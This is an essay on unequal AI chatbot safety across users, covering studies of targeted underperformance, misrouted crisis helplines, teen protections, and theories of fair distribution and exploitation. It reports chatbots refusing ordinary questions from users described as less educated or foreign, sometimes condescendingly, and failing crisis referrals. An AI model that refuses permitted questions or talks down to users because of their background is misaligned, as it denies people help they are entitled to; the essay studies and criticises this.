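A chatbot told about someone's surgery can warn them against lifting weights. But information about a user can also make a model's answers worse. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found this when they described different users to three models in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*.

The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They asked each question both on its own and after a short biography. One biography introduced a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston, and another a man called Alexei from a small Russian village who had little schooling and spoke imperfect English.

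On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The science questions allow a cleaner comparison because, for one experiment, the team wrote biographies that differed only in education and country.

| User described | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
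| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

In this experiment, GPT-4 performed almost equally well for everyone. Llama did worse with all four biographies than with none, and nearly as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian. But in another experiment, with different biographies, all three models did worse on the science questions for less educated users, whether American, Iranian or Chinese. GPT-4 lost two or three points and Llama lost 12 to 15. Llama scored slightly higher for highly educated users than with no biography, so the extra text alone can't explain its drop for less educated users. The wording of a biography seems to matter too, since Llama scored 67% for one highly educated American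 and about 90% for two others.

Claude had the largest single fall in accuracy, about 26 percentage points, when the user was both Iranian and less educated. For the educated user in the table, being Iranian made no difference to its accuracy.

Some of that fall came from refusals, which counted against accuracy. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. It declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the fishing and folk music in his biography. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

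But Claude may sometimes have taken the biography as a role to play. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". Here it was speaking as the person in the biography rather than talking down to him. The prompt gave a biography and then a question without explaining how they were related, so the mistake was easy to make. That doesn't excuse the refusals in which Claude clearly addressed the user, and a real person would find either kind of reply useless.

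Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version in March 2026, which may make the results look more current than they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all replaced the models they tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The researchers also admit that most of their biographies were caricatures written by a language model. Few real users introduce themselves in such terms, although a chatbot with a memory may gradually collect the same facts.

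Newer research has varied how people write instead of how they describe themselves. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge in standard English. It got 68.8% right when the same questions were written in English typical of Arabic speakers, and 73.7% in English typical of French speakers. Typing errors alone lowered the score only to 80.8%, even at the highest rate tested. Unusual phrasing can make a question ambiguous to anyone, which may explain part of the drop. Still, with a drop of 12 to 17 points in a fairly recent model, people who write to a chatbot in English as a second language may get worse answers even if they never mention where they come from.

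*Lost in Translation* (2026) found that people whose prompts were poorly organised or had a narrow vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. These weaknesses matter less for safety than a wrong fact does, but a badly organised answer about a child's fever is easier to misread.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella want chatbots to check their advice against information about the user. This would probably prevent some serious mistakes, but the findings on Claude suggest that the same information can lead to worse answers for people with little education. Such checks also require a company to keep more information about people's health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest limiting the danger by storing the profile on the user's device, letting it expire or giving the user control over it. A company that builds such a system should test whether it helps less educated users as much as everyone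 else.

### Crisis lines for the wrong country

Giving someone in danger a working phone number is one of the simplest safeguards, but many chatbots have failed to do it outside the United States. Hart tested chatbots from London in late 2025 for *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, an article on the technology site The Verge. Hart's message mentioned thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line.

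ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave correct British helpline numbers straight away, and suitable ones for other countries when Hart used software to appear to be in those countries. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI pointed to American helplines, though some added a few international numbers or asked for a location. Meta AI refused to help, then offered services in Florida when Hart removed the mention of self-harm. Meta called this a technical glitch and fixed it. Grok wouldn't engage with the message, though it named an international organisation. At times during the testing, it told Hart to subscribe for more use.

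When asked, Claude and Meta AI could both work out that Hart was in London. They had the information needed for a better answer but didn't use it, so the failure looks easy to fix.

Hart, a journalist, sent only one message, but a larger test had similar results. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent increasingly alarming messages to 29 chatbots, including apps designed for mental health. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country, according to Scienceline. Most of the numbers were American, according to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. The researchers considered none of the 29 chatbots' responses adequate.

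An American number does little for someone in Poland or Nigeria, and the psychologist Vaile Wright told Hart that it could leave a person feeling even more hopeless. In the model above, a wrong number leaves b high when the user most needs backup.

OpenAI's record shows how this kind of gap can open and then narrow. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had begun adapting crisis resources to local areas in the United States and Europe and planned to reach other markets later. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, by September 2026 ChatGPT was showing helplines based on the user's location, chosen with a partner, ThroughLine. Someone in Kano may therefore no longer have to search a directory. But a local number helps only if someone answers it in a language the caller speaks, and OpenAI has little control over that.

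### Extra protection for teenagers

Companies can also treat people unequally to protect the vulnerable. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that it turns on for users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17. The app reduces sensitive content, and teenagers can't switch this off. It reminds them to take breaks and that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI's rules forbid the model from using romantic language with them or encouraging emotional dependence. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and get alerts in some high-risk situations.

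Some of these protections apply on both free and paid plans. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, teenagers see no adverts on any plan. A 15-year-old on the free plan is therefore better protected in this respect than a 40-year-old on the same plan, a difference few people would call unfair to the adult.

It is harder to establish whether the protections work. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch. It based its "Unacceptable Risk" rating on a comparison of the two rounds.

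Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. The institute requires a score of at least 95% on five especially severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. It also still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person. This is consistent with OpenAI's own October tests, in which the free model's score for emotional reliance among under-18s fell sharply.

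Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts to parents. The likely explanation for the missing alerts, the institute infers, is that they depend on a long history and not on how serious a message is. If so, a parent who links an account during a crisis could wait weeks for a warning and take the silence as a good sign.

The institute also found that some protections got worse after the launch. It's hard to tell whether the teen mode caused this, because OpenAI switched ChatGPT to new models in the same month, and in OpenAI's tests those models broke the rules on self-harm more often in long conversations. The institute gets some funding from technology companies, including makers of products it assesses, but says it has full editorial control. This funding would more obviously give it a reason to be lenient than harsh.

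A safeguard for a vulnerable group also depends on identifying its members. OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from when and how they use ChatGPT. The institute's testers registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days. A 13-year-old who lies about their age when signing up may therefore get the protections meant for adults.

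Stricter filters don't guarantee better answers, because a filter that blocks self-harm instructions doesn't stop a reply that gently agrees with a delusion. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it blocked rule-breaking replies more strictly for minors and for anyone using ChatGPT without an account. Two days later, Elaine Shen and colleagues began sending ChatGPT messages from imagined people with psychosis, and the version that needed no account gave the worst replies.

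OpenAI intends teenagers to get more protection than adults, but the institute mainly compared teenage accounts before and after the launch. To find out whether teenagers are better protected, testers would have to send the same prompts from teenage and adult accounts on the same day.

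## What do theories of fair distribution say about unequal safety?

Most theories of fair distribution support making a badly protected group much safer if a well-protected group loses only a little. They differ on whether larger losses are justified, and on whether a safety gap is bad in itself or only because of the harm people suffer. Applying them all to one invented case makes these differences easier to see.

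### The case

Two equally large groups use the same chatbot, and each has a million conversations a month. Each month, bad answers cause 10 serious harms, such as deaths or lasting injuries, in the first group and 30 in the second.

The company could equalise the groups by stripping safeguards from the first until both suffer 30. It could move engineers from the first group's language to the second's, which might turn out to be a cheap repair or a costly one. Or it could withdraw the chatbot from the second group. Assume that these people would then turn to worse sources, and that the same questions would lead to 50 serious harms. (Whether a weak product really beats none is a separate dispute.)

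| Option | Harms in first group | Harms in second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Equalise | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cheap repair | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Costly repair | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| Withdraw | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, would look only at the last column. They would choose the cheap repair and reject the costly one, which causes two more harms than doing nothing.

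A company that counted only the harms in its own conversations would rank withdrawal first. It would record 10 harms and no safety gap, since the second group would have no users left.

### Is the gap bad in itself?

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two reasons for wanting equality. *Telic* egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. *Deontic* egalitarians think that someone who distributes things unequally can treat people unjustly, but they don't think inequality is bad in itself.

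Parfit tests the difference between telic and deontic egalitarianism with two groups who don't know about each other. In one version of their world, half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. A telic egalitarian can prefer the second version even though the average is lower. A deontic egalitarian has no egalitarian reason to prefer it, because nobody caused the inequality. English and Hausa speakers who have never compared their chatbots' answers are in a similar position, except that one company serves both groups and could change how it treats them.

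On many deontic views, how the inequality arose matters a great deal. Parfit imagines that we are about to share something out equally when a gust of wind scatters it unequally. Some deontic egalitarians would see no reason to redistribute it, since the wind can't be unjust. The shortage of Hausa text on the web is a bit like the wind, because no AI company caused it, but writing nearly all of the safety examples in English is a company's decision. A deontic egalitarian could therefore condemn a gap caused by the examples and excuse one caused by the shortage of text, even though the person with tuberculosis gets the same bad advice in both cases.

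Some of these views appeal to reciprocity and hold that people who produce something together should get equal shares of it. Parfit points out that such views give nothing to people who can't contribute, and that related views leave out foreigners. Free ChatGPT users contribute because OpenAI trains on their conversations by default. That gives them some claim to a share, though subscribers can reply that they also contribute money.

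Telic egalitarians have to admit that stripping safeguards from the first group would be better *in one way*, because it is the only option in the table that leaves no gap. If equality were all that mattered, it would be the best option. Telic egalitarians don't recommend it, since they also care about well-being, and it would seriously harm 20 more people a month and make nobody safer. Still, many people find the admission absurd. Parfit calls this the *levelling-down objection*, and his version of the case is blinding everyone who can see, which does nothing for the blind.

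Parfit (2012) later argued that we should reject a theory that gives implausible reasons, even when its overall verdicts are right. So it doesn't help to answer that levelling down would still be worse overall.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the admission but rejects the principle that makes it look absurd. This principle, which he calls the Slogan, is that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. But suppose one generation uses up the world's resources, and its choices also change which children are born. The people born later would never have existed otherwise, so they may be no worse off, but the outcome still seems worse. Or compare a world where saints flourish and sinners don't with one where the saints do just as well and the sinners flourish too. The second world is worse for nobody, but many people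 would still think it less just.

If the Slogan is false, unfairness could make an outcome worse in one respect without hurting anyone. Temkin concludes that equality matters somewhat, but is not all that matters.

That is a good reply to anyone who treats the objection as conclusive, but it doesn't make equalising at 30 look any better. The case of the saints depends on what people deserve, and neither group of chatbot users did anything to deserve its harm rate.

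Companies are unlikely to remove safeguards for the sake of equality. A milder form of levelling down is more likely, such as a rule against releasing a new safeguard in English until it also works in Hausa. During the wait, English speakers would suffer harms that the safeguard could have prevented, and no Hausa speaker would be safer. The rule might still be worth having if it made the company finish the Hausa version sooner, but even someone who sees no value in equality could accept that practical reason.

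### Priority to people who are worse off

Parfit suggests that many people who think they want equality really hold what he calls the Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares them to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. In the same way, a badly off person's claim to help doesn't depend on anyone else being better off.

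Supporters of this view, called prioritarians, have no reason to equalise at 30, because nobody gains. They would approve of the cheap repair. The costly repair prevents four harms in the second group and causes six in the first, so they would accept it only if a harm in the second group counted more than one and a half times as much as one in the first. Parfit admits that the view includes no rule for how much extra weight to give, so people have to use their judgement.

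Harms in the second group may not deserve extra weight, because someone left paralysed by bad advice is about as badly off in either group. The second group's members are worse off only if greater risk itself counts as a disadvantage, or if their lives were already going worse in other ways.

Parfit describes three ways to decide who is worse off: by people's lives as a whole, by their situation now, or by how urgent their needs are. Over a whole life, a Hausa speaker in Kano will often be worse off than an English speaker in London. But language is an unreliable guide to who is worse off. Icelandic has little digital text, yet its speakers live in one of the world's richest countries, while many poor Nigerians write to chatbots in English. A prioritarian with a limited budget might help those Nigerians before the Icelanders, even if the chatbot made more mistakes in Icelandic.

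Temkin objects that the Priority View isn't concerned with equality at all. If the company cut the first group's harms from 10 to 1 and left the second group at 30, a prioritarian would see only an improvement. Something like this happened in July 2026, when ChatGPT subscribers got a better model for health questions and free users kept the one they had. A prioritarian would have preferred to give the better model to free users, if it cost the same, but would still be glad that somebody got it. A telic egalitarian would have mixed feelings, because the change helped subscribers but widened the gap between them and free users.

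### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected equality as an aim in his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He argued that each person should have enough, and that once everyone does, it doesn't matter morally if some have more. *Enough Is Too Much*, by Knight, quotes him as saying that people have enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be.

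This view, *sufficientarianism*, naturally supports a safety floor. Paula Casal, one of its best-known critics, split it into two claims in a 2007 article, *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*. The positive claim is that people living above some threshold matters. The negative claim is that other principles of distribution, such as equality and priority, are irrelevant. She accepted the positive claim but rejected the negative one.

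Her objections also apply to the two groups. Suppose "enough" safety means that a group suffers no more than a certain number of serious harms per million conversations.

| Limit | Who has enough now (10 and 30) | Who has enough after the cheap repair (12 and 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Both groups | Both groups |
| 25 | First group only | Both groups |
| 15 | First group only | First group only |
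| 11 | First group only | Neither group |

With a limit of 25, the theory gives the answer most people would want. With a limit of 35, everyone has enough, so the gap doesn't matter, whatever its cause and however large it is within the limit. Even if the company left the gap in place out of contempt for the second group, a strict sufficientarian would not object to the distribution. Knight calls this the *indifference objection*.

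Counting how many people have enough causes problems below the threshold. With a limit of 15, the cheap repair leaves that count unchanged, though it prevents eight harms overall. With a limit of 11, the repair lowers the count, because the first group no longer has enough and the second still doesn't. Critics call a related problem *inverted priority*, in which a tiny benefit that lifts someone over the threshold counts for more than a huge benefit to someone far below it.

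Knight argues that most current sufficientarians avoid both objections by holding a more moderate view. They want people to have enough, or to come as close to enough as possible, and they allow other principles to matter once that is done. On this version, the cheap repair is a clear improvement even with a limit of 11, because it reduces the two groups' combined excess over the limit from 19 harms to 10.

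But most of them still give the threshold absolute priority, which Knight thinks is too much. Suppose the limit is 19 and the repair has left the second group at 20. The company could bring that group down to 19 by moving more engineers, but this would raise the first group from 12 to 18. Six more people would be seriously harmed to spare one, and an absolute sufficientarian would have to approve because both groups would then have enough. Knight prefers to treat sufficiency as one value to weigh against others.

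In *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Farrelly (2007) agrees with Casal that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them. He also worries that the principle doesn't account for costs and gives little help when disadvantaged groups compete with each other. For example, a company with a single team of native-speaking reviewers may have to choose between Hausa, with 30 harms per million, and Twi, with 40 per million but far fewer speakers. Both exceed the limit, so the limit alone can't be used to decide which language to start with.

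In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024), Casal restates the positive claim more precisely, as a demand to prevent serious harms such as hunger and insecurity, which have a special moral urgency. She writes of "adequate protection" because nobody can guarantee that everyone will have enough, since no treatment could help some patients. That wording suits chatbots well, because every chatbot will sometimes give a harmful answer.

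A natural threshold for risk is hard to find, though. A starving person who eats eventually has enough food, but reducing the number of serious harms doesn't make the remaining ones less bad for their victims. The level of risk that is reasonable to accept may also change as the technology improves. A rate of 30 harms per million might have seemed tolerable when no chatbot did better, but it is harder to accept when people using the same product in another language face 10.

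A safety floor can still be defended as a policy. As Knight notes, utilitarians and prioritarians can also support thresholds when they are a useful means to another goal. A regulator might set a limit of 25 harms because limits are easy to check, without believing that 24 harms are acceptable and 26 are unjust.

### Does Rawls's theory reach a company's products?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued for the *difference principle*, which holds that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Applied to the two groups, it favours the cheap repair, which lowers the worse-off group's figure to 20. If only the costly repair were available, the principle would favour that too, because it would lower the figure from 30 to 26 and the first group would still be the safer of the two.

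Temkin notes that Rawls wrote as if he held two versions of the principle. The strict version accepts an inequality only if it helps the worse-off group. The looser version allows gains for the better-off as long as the worse-off don't lose by them. If no repair is possible, the first group's lower rate does nothing for the second, so the strict version would require equalising at 30, which brings back levelling down. The looser version would allow the inequality to remain.

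The July update for ChatGPT subscribers was acceptable on the looser version because free users lost nothing. On the strict version, it was acceptable only if it eventually helped them, for example by bringing in money for better free models. Free users did get a better model in August, but outsiders can't tell whether subscriptions paid for it.

Rawls probably wouldn't have applied the principle to a chatbot. He meant it for the "basic structure" of society, its main political and economic institutions, and he warned that his principles might not suit the rules of private associations. He also meant it to apply within one society, and London and Kano are in different ones. He proposed much weaker duties between peoples. The principle also covers the distribution of general resources such as income and wealth, not the quality of particular goods.

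The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought the first of these limits was a mistake. He argued that a society can't be just if its people follow fair rules but act selfishly wherever the rules allow it. If he was right, a company's engineers and managers can't leave fairness to the government.

Even on Rawls's own view, the principle could apply to chatbots indirectly. Laws on product safety, competition and consumer rights are part of the basic structure, so a government could ask which rules for AI companies would be best for its poorest citizens. A company that obeyed those rules could still offer a safer plan to paying users. This reading seems the most plausible, but it offers little guidance on gaps between countries.

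### Language as bad luck

Arneson (1999) describes the aim of *luck egalitarians* as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Nobody chooses their native language, so luck egalitarians have a strong reason to object to a gap in AI safety between English and Hausa.

Parfit sets out a series of cases that leads towards this view. First, resources fall on some people and not on others. Then people work equally hard, but some have better soil. Then some are born with more talent. At each step, it gets harder to say why the lucky deserve to keep the whole difference. English speakers are close to the start of the series, because a user in London did nothing to fill the web with English.

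Parfit cautions that even if the lucky didn't earn their advantage, and so have no principled objection to losing it, it doesn't follow that everyone should have the same. A utilitarian could agree that the advantage is unearned and still reject equalizing it because that would increase the total harm.

Whether a user pays is partly a matter of choice and partly a matter of luck. Most luck egalitarians would accept the consequences for a well-paid Londoner who chooses the free plan to save money. But someone for whom a subscription costs as much as a week's food has little choice. A user in Kano could also choose to write in English, but that may not close the gap, since ChatGPT can do worse on questions in second-language English.

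A bad answer can hurt people who made no choice at all. For example, ChatGPT advised against screening a baby for tuberculosis, and the baby hadn't chosen a plan, a language or a parent.

### Second-class service and second-class people

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked luck egalitarianism in her 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* In her view, its supporters had become absorbed in correcting unfair luck and had forgotten that egalitarian movements fought to end oppression. *Relational* egalitarians like Anderson want people to live together as equals, without some dominating others or looking down on them.

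They don't have to object to every difference in quality. Flying economy doesn't by itself make someone inferior to a first-class passenger, and neither does getting worse answers to hard questions than a subscriber gets. The objection is stronger when poor service leaves people unable to stand up for themselves. Anderson, as quoted by Knight, would guarantee all citizens "effective access to the social conditions of freedom", however imprudently they live. If people come to depend on chatbots to understand a court letter or an employment contract, those with unreliable chatbots could be at the mercy of landlords and employers who have better ones.

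How a chatbot addresses people matters too, even when it does no physical harm. Claude 3 Opus gave condescending refusals to users described as having little schooling. Relational egalitarians would consider this one of the worst failures, but a test that counted only serious harms would miss it.

They also have their own reasons to reject some kinds of equal treatment. In the 1960s, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. Everyone lost access equally, but the closure still insulted the city's Black residents. Withdrawing a chatbot from Hausa speakers could be a similar insult if the company could fix the problem but thought them not worth the money. It would be less insulting if the company explained the danger and was working on a fix.

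This approach gives no way to compare numbers of harms. A relational egalitarian can explain why contempt is wrong, but not whether preventing four harms in one group justifies six harms in another.

### Complaints before and after the harm

The figures so far are total harms for each group, but nobody knows in advance which users will be harmed, so each user faces a risk. Someone in the second group who has 1,000 conversations faces about a 3% chance of serious harm, compared with 1% in the first group.

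*Contractualists* assess such risks by comparing the complaints of individuals. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find those principles, he compares the strongest objection any one person has to each option, so small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one.

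Contractualists compare people's complaints, but they disagree about whether a complaint depends on a person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed or on what actually happens to that person. Johann Frick defends the first view, which is called *ex ante*. The second is called *ex post*.

Frick illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise leaves them unharmed. Every parent might reasonably prefer the second vaccine, and on the ex ante view that is enough to justify choosing it. But about 1,000 children will die, and on the ex post view each of them has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

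Both views favor the repair that takes only a little safety from the first group. One view compares what people stand to gain or lose before any harm occurs. Over 1,000 conversations, the repair would make each member of the second group one percentage point safer and each member of the first group 0.2 points less safe. The other view compares the harms people actually suffer, which are equally bad in both groups. Scanlon allows numbers to break such ties, so sparing ten people outweighs hurting two.

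They also both tend to reject the repair that makes the first group less safe. Each member of that group would lose 0.6 points of safety, while each member of the second would gain 0.4, so six more people would be harmed and four would be spared. An ex ante contractualist could still accept the repair by arguing that people already at higher risk have a stronger complaint.

The larger disagreement is about whether to release a chatbot at all. A product used by a billion people will give most of them modest help and contribute to some deaths. On the ex post view, the complaint of a user who dies outweighs the modest help everyone else gets. That reasoning would also seem to rule out most cars and aeroplanes. The ex ante view avoids this conclusion, because a small risk can be worth taking for each person.

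But the gamble has to be worth taking for *each* person, and an average can't show whether it is. Suppose the second group would suffer only 25 harms without the chatbot, rather than 50. Since they suffer 30 with it, the chatbot would make them less safe. The average might still look good because of benefits to the first group, but a Hausa speaker could object to being made less safe.

The ex ante view also has the odd implication that a company could weaken its users' complaints by not studying them, for example by never testing in Hausa. When a company knows nothing about a user, that person's risk looks average. Once it learns about their past surgery or native language, it may see that their risk is much higher, which makes their complaint stronger.

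A third view, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, may avoid this. It still makes the comparison before any harm occurs, but it uses objective risk, the real chance of harm, rather than the chance suggested by the available evidence. If a Hausa speaker's real risk is three times as high, ignorance of that doesn't weaken the complaint. This seems right for safety gaps, where a company can usually find out the risk by testing.

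### Where the verdicts part

No theory favours withdrawal in the invented case, but that depends on the assumption that the second group would suffer 50 harms without the chatbot. All of them favour the cheap repair except versions of sufficientarianism with an awkwardly placed threshold. The theories disagree more about equalising and the costly repair.

| Theory | Equalise at 30? | Costly repair (16 and 26)? |
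|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No | No, because it adds two harms |
| Telic equality | Better in one way, worse overall | Yes, if the smaller gap is worth two harms |
| Priority | No | Yes, if harms in the second group count over 1.5 times as much |
| Sufficiency, with a limit of 25 | No | Yes, if getting closer to the limit counts |
| Difference principle, if it applies | Only on the strict version, and only if no repair is possible | Yes |
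| Luck egalitarianism | As for telic equality, if the gap is unchosen | As for telic equality, if the gap is unchosen |
| Relational equality | No | Depends on how the gap affects people's standing |
| Contractualism | No | Probably not |

The costly repair seems hard to justify if the victims in both groups would be equally badly off. It is easier to justify if the second group is also poorer and has fewer doctors, which is often true of people who use a low-resource language. So in practice the decision may depend less on which theory is chosen than on facts about the second group that a safety test doesn't measure.

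### How safety differs from money

Philosophers usually illustrate these theories with income or general well-being. A government that underpays people this year can compensate them next year, but later improvements can't help someone who has died. This weakens the argument that unequal safety is acceptable because free users will get today's best model in a year.

Users also can't see how safe their chatbot is, because a wrong answer about tuberculosis pills can be as fluent as a right one. Luck egalitarians hold people responsible for risks they knowingly choose, but few free users know how their model's medical scores compare with the paid model's. Until companies publish such comparisons in a form ordinary people can use, users' choice of the free plan is a weak justification for a safety gap.

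The two-group example does not apply to safeguards that mainly protect people other than the user. If a filter against weapon instructions works well in English but badly in Hausa, English speakers are no safer than Hausa speakers, because an attacker can use either language. Improving the Hausa filter therefore protects people in London as well as in Kano, so a company has good reason to do it even if it does not care about equality.

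## Is a weaker free product fair if the alternative is no product?

A weaker free chatbot can be fair if the company would otherwise have to shrink or close the free plan. That defence works reasonably well for a smaller model, because a large one costs much more to run. It doesn't justify leaving out a safeguard that would cost almost nothing to add, because the company could realistically offer a slightly safer free chatbot instead.

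### The case for tiers

Free users get a service that many of them could not afford to buy. A tuberculosis patient in Kano with no doctor nearby can ask about their pills at midnight for the price of a data connection. If the answer is better than a neighbour's guess, the patient is safer than before, even if a subscriber in London gets a better answer.

Subscribers and advertisers help pay for the computers that run free AI products. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents adverts as a way to let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. It also describes the cheap Go plan, which had launched in 171 countries since the previous August. Fewer people would subscribe if the free plan were just as good, so a rule giving everyone the same model could reduce the money that funds the free plan.

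Free users also get improvements later. In June 2026, the free model caught up with OpenAI's best on health tests at a fraction of the cost, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. OpenAI also monitored real conversations and found that the share of health answers with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months.

Insisting that everyone get the best model could hurt the poorest people. Suppose a company can spend $1 million a month on free users. Its small model costs 10 cents per user and its large one 50 cents, so it can serve 10 million people with the small model or 2 million with the large one. Each month, serious harm befalls 6 in every million users of the small model, 4 in every million users of the large one, and 10 in every million people who have no chatbot and rely on worse sources. Giving all 10 million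 people the small model leads to 60 serious harms a month, compared with 88 if 2 million get the large model and the rest get nothing. The company would probably turn away people in poor countries first, because advertisers pay less to reach them.

### The non-worseness claim

The case for tiers relies on the idea that giving people something can't be worse than giving them nothing. Philosophers have examined this idea in work on *exploitation*, or taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. Many people condemn the trader, but hardly anyone condemns those who stayed at home and helped nobody.

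The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named the principle behind this puzzle the *non-worseness claim*. It holds that a deal which benefits someone can't be worse than offering that person nothing, as long as certain conditions hold. Applied to a free chatbot, the argument runs like this:

1. The company has a right to offer free users nothing.
2. Free users and the company both gain from the free plan.
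3. Free users consent to it.
4. The plan harms nobody else.
5. A deal that meets these conditions can't be morally worse than no deal.
6. So a weaker free chatbot can't be morally worse than no free chatbot.

A company usually has the right to offer nothing, and few people think OpenAI had a duty to launch a free chatbot. But some situations create a duty to help, as when someone holding a lifebelt sees a swimmer drowning. A company whose chatbot is already talking to a person who has taken an overdose is in a similar position, so it can't defend a poor answer by saying it had no duty to answer at all.

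The premise about gain is harder to check, because some users can lose even when users gain on average. Suppose 10,000 people with a worrying symptom start asking a free chatbot. Without it, 6,000 of them would have asked a pharmacist, and 12 of those would have come to serious harm. The other 4,000 would have asked nobody, and 80 of those would have come to serious harm. If the chatbot's advice leads to serious harm in 0.6% of cases, 36 people in the first group and 24 in the second are harmed. The total falls from 92 to 60, but the people who would have asked a pharmacist now face three times the risk. Some of them may still gain overall, because they save a journey and a fee. Others would have kept going to the pharmacist if they had known about the added risk.

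OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT doesn't replace professional care. But in the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, it often failed to send people to a professional or played down the urgency. The Decoder expects OpenAI to defend its tiers by pointing out that both the free and the paid model scored higher than doctors' written answers. It also notes that a written test leaves out what doctors learn by examining a patient, so a high score doesn't prove that someone who skips the doctor is better off.

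Free users consent to the plan, but consent counts for less when people don't know what they are agreeing to. OpenAI has announced that subscribers get a stronger model for health, but a patient in Kano is unlikely to have read the announcement. Many free users would accept the weaker model even if they knew, but some would also ask a pharmacist or pay for one month while they were ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this kind of ignorance as a possible reason for a government to intervene, because people may know that a deal is better than nothing without knowing that an even better one exists.

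The premise that the product harms no one else is false when it is used this widely. Someone who stops tuberculosis treatment early because of bad advice can develop a resistant infection and pass it on. A defender could reply that good advice also protects outsiders, perhaps more often than bad advice harms them. That may be true, but the argument then depends on adding up gains and losses across society, rather than on a private deal between two willing parties.

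Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt that the conclusion would follow even if all the conditions held. An employer might have no duty to hire anyone, but hire men and women for the same job and pay the women less. The women may be better off with the job than without it, but many people would still think this worse than never opening the business, because choosing to deal with people brings a duty to treat them fairly.

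*Exploitation, Social Justice*, a blog essay, points out that if exploiting vulnerable people is no worse than neglecting them, neglect may be worse than most people think. In that case, a company that offers nothing to Hausa speakers deserves some blame, and doing better than that company isn't much of an achievement.

A deal can also be wrong even if a government should not ban it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, an article about sweatshops, argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing because allowing it does more good. Banning weak free chatbots would do nothing about the shortage of doctors that leads people to rely on chatbots.

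### Can a free service exploit its users?

A company could exploit people even by giving them a free product, because it also gains from them. Free users see adverts, OpenAI trains its models on their conversations by default, and some later subscribe. To decide whether this is exploitation, we need a way to tell when the company's gain is unfair.

Comparing how much each side gains is a poor test of whether a deal is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a desperately thirsty person who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that costs the seller almost nothing. If the buyer values staying alive at $1 million, the buyer gets 99.9% of the total gain, so by this test the buyer is exploiting the seller. A free user whose chatbot recognises a heart attack also gains far more than the company earns from adverts, but that is little evidence either way about whether the deal is fair.

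Wertheimer suggested judging whether a deal is fair by asking what the price would be in a competitive market where neither side was under undue pressure or lacked information. Users of free chatbots face fairly little pressure, because several companies offer one, but they can't easily compare how safe the chatbots are, so competition does little to improve safety. Lacking information doesn't by itself make a deal unfair, though. Students lack the knowledge that universities sell them, and people don't usually call that exploitation unless the university deceives them.

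Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder think it is exploitation to profit from people with unmet basic needs without making sure that the deal meets those needs. On this view, it matters a lot that many free users have no doctor. But it is hard to say how much a single transaction should do to meet someone's needs. Profiting from misfortune also isn't always exploitation, since a builder can fairly charge the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down.

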